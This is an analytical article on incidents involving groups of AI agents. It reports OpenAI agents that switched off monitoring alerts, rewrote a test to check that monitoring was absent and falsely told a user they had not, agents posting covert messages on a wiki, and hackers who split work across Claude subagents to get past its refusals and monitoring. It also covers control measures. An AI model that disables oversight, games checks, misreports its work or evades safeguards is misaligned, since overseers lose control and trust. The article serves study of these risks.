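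METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published assessments of three models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Public accounts usually leave out the agents' reasoning, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes as important for working out causes.

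Outsiders can also see coordination where there is none. When Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

### Groups that people designed

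In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to subagents, which got the campaign past Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. People planned this division of labour and the agents carried it out, so the behaviour was not emergent.

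The case does show why checking each agent separately can fail. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as honest customers to request each of five steps. The chance that a customer is an attacker is 0.5% given one of these requests, but about 76% given all five, if the requests are otherwise independent. A developer can therefore catch far more attacks by linking the agents that work for one customer. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that attackers have since begun to use software built for running hacking agents, and some of this software can run many agents at once.

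Linking customers' requests would not have stopped the boards on OpenAI's server or the German wiki, because no customer was responsible for them. In such cases, the developer has to monitor its own agents and the places where they could leave messages.

Teams of agents that people design can also fail in unplanned ways. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of agents that DeepMind built to solve mathematics problems. Some of the agents began to cheat, and others began to counter the cheating. Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 arose when agents delegated ordinary programming work, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

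On 3 October a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' feedback into test tasks and told it not to send any messages. The agent passed some of the work to a subagent, which considered whether the instruction also covered alerts from a monitoring system. The initial plan was to keep the necessary alerts, but the parent agent then decided that the instruction covered them, and the subagent switched them off.

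Three days later, an agent moving a program to new code received a warning from another agent never to disable monitoring, even temporarily. Its subagent read the work instructions as permission to leave the monitoring out, and changed a test to check that monitoring was absent. The main agent later falsely told the user that it had not removed any active monitoring.

OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened and has not concluded that the agents meant to escape oversight. The incidents look more like miscoordination than collusion, at least until the false statement. In both cases, as an instruction passed between agents, it took on a meaning its author hadn't intended.

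### Moltbook and human steering

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention early in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that one agent assured human readers that the agents were "just building", and that others seemed to be inventing a religion. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, at first compared it to the start of a science-fiction takeoff. Fortune also raised the possibility that Moltbook was guerrilla marketing.

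Such posts are not enough to show emergent behaviour. An agent's owner can instruct it to found a religion, and a reader who sees only the post cannot tell whether that happened. Viral posts are also a biased sample. If people dictated 1% of all posts, and those posts were 50 times as likely as the rest to go viral, they would make up about a third of viral posts.

Even without human steering, agents might write about religion because their models were trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that do so. To separate the effect of that training from the network's influence, researchers would have to run their own agents with known instructions and let only some of them read the others' posts.

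It is very unlikely that people steered the agents that posted on the German wiki. OpenAI had tried to prevent its agents from posting, and hardly anyone visited the site, so a person would have had little obvious reason to tell them to post there.

### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws two broader conclusions from these incidents. The first is that failures are correlated across copies of a model. The AISI test suggests that this correlation can be far from complete, because 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved no unsanctioned action. The runs used different prompts and networks, so we can't estimate the correlation precisely from them. Anderson acknowledges that the expected correlation depends on why such failures happen.

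He also concludes that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He gives three mechanisms for this, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Group formation depends on which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals, and that 90% of these get stuck and look for partners, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 90 ambitious agents and 1,980 modest ones look for partners, so ambitious agents make up about 4% of those looking, compared with 1% of all agents.

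Anderson expects this effect to grow as models improve, because agents with easy goals will get stuck less often. If only 0.9% of the modest agents got stuck, half of the agents looking for partners would be ambitious, but the total number looking would fall from 2,070 to about 180. On these numbers, better models would make groups more ambitious but much smaller, unless people also give more agents ambitious goals, which seems likely as developers assign them larger tasks.

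Goals drift within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious ones will want more influence and try harder to spread them. But an ambitious goal still spreads more slowly than a modest one if its holder contacts three times as many agents and each is only a quarter as likely to adopt it. Anderson says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily per attempt. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones.

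Shutting down groups of agents or erasing their messages tends to select for groups that are more persistent and better hidden. Anderson's example is the message board that agents rebuilt after OpenAI had erased it. But selection can change groups over time only if survivors pass something on, and in this case only the models' tendency to build a board persisted.

The wiki is a better example. Pages were deleted in alphabetical order, so messages that were hard to delete, such as the ZZZ page, were more likely to survive. But the deletions did not make the agents more ambitious, and the ZZZ page was a backup for a question about construction wages.

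Groups could also pass on traits through training. Accounts of these incidents will probably enter the training data of future models, although Anderson doesn't expect this to have a large effect. Rewards are a more direct route, since OpenAI found that its agents sometimes earned them for unauthorised communication. Such rewards favour undetected cheating, which is dangerous in itself, but not larger goals.

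Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face group gives mixed evidence, because it kept to the modest goal of passing its evaluation. The agents on the wiki and in AISI's test did too, and the wiki was in use for about six weeks, which left more time for drift. But three groups are too few to rule out drift. Even if half of all such groups became more ambitious, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did.

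### Were the tests to blame?

A simpler objection is that the testers created the problem. OpenAI weakened its models' safeguards and gave them impossible tasks, so the attack may be weak evidence of how agents behave in normal use. AISI also switched off the filters that block hacking and gave its agents open internet access. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

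AISI accepts that its choices helped make the behaviour possible, but it doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains it. Agents sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it has found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Testers cannot prevent every impossible task either. According to The Indian Express, in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its practice target the wrong network address, which made its task unsolvable. The model had no way to quit. It looked for other routes to the target and gained access to real systems. An agent can therefore get stuck without a mistake by the tester, but this incident does not explain why agents would then work together.

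The objection is weakest for the wiki. The agents there were looking up public facts and sharing the answers, so the questions were almost certainly answerable. They were short of time, and copying an answer was quicker than finding it. Unsanctioned coordination can therefore arise without impossible tasks, as long as another agent's work is useful and there is somewhere to leave it.

In the Hugging Face, AISI and wiki cases, the agents were all being trained or tested on a task with a definite answer. Many agents in everyday use have no identical copies working on the same question, so they have less to gain from sharing. That may change as companies run thousands of copies on one code base. The October incidents, however, occurred in ordinary work with models that were already public, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out. But those agents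 were part of authorised teams, so the incidents don't show whether separate agents would seek one another out.

### One owner, several owners or nobody in charge

The Australian government has published advice on which controls to use in each of these settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises a study the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It classifies groups of agents by who controls them, because that determines who can step in when something goes wrong.

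| Who controls the agents | Main added concern | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| **One organisation** | Misunderstandings and errors that spread | Fixed formats for messages, a mix of models, an agent that keeps the group on task, saved states to return to |
| **Several organisations with shared rules** | Conflict and collusion | Shared monitoring of messages, reasoning and actions, tests of whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is watching, automatic shutoffs |
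| **No common authority** | Fake identities and damage to shared systems | Narrow permissions, or dealing only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards |

The department describes the work as a framework and a catalogue, and its summary doesn't measure how much any control reduces failures. Its main example of a failure among agents with a single owner is AI Village's list of 93 contacts that never existed. The department attributes such failures partly to agents sharing one model, and recommends mixing models. But the agents in AI Village already ran on models from different developers, and they all believed in the list.

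Other evidence suggests that these controls have limits. Fixed message formats work only on approved channels, and the agents on the wiki made their own channels. An agent in charge of others can spread a mistake instead of correcting it, as when the parent agent at OpenAI told its subagent to switch off the alerts.

When the agents belong to several owners, the department suggests looking for synchronised price changes and stopping trade when a suspicious pattern appears. Honest sellers also change their prices together when a common cost changes, so such an alarm would be more useful if it compared prices with costs. The owners would have to agree to share their cost data.

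The classification also fits the wiki badly. One company, OpenAI, controlled all the agents, so they belong in the first row, where the department expects the owner to be able to inspect and stop every agent. But the agents were writing on a volunteer's website, whose administrator could only delete pages. OpenAI could inspect and stop the agents, yet they had been posting for four weeks before anyone from its network visited the site.
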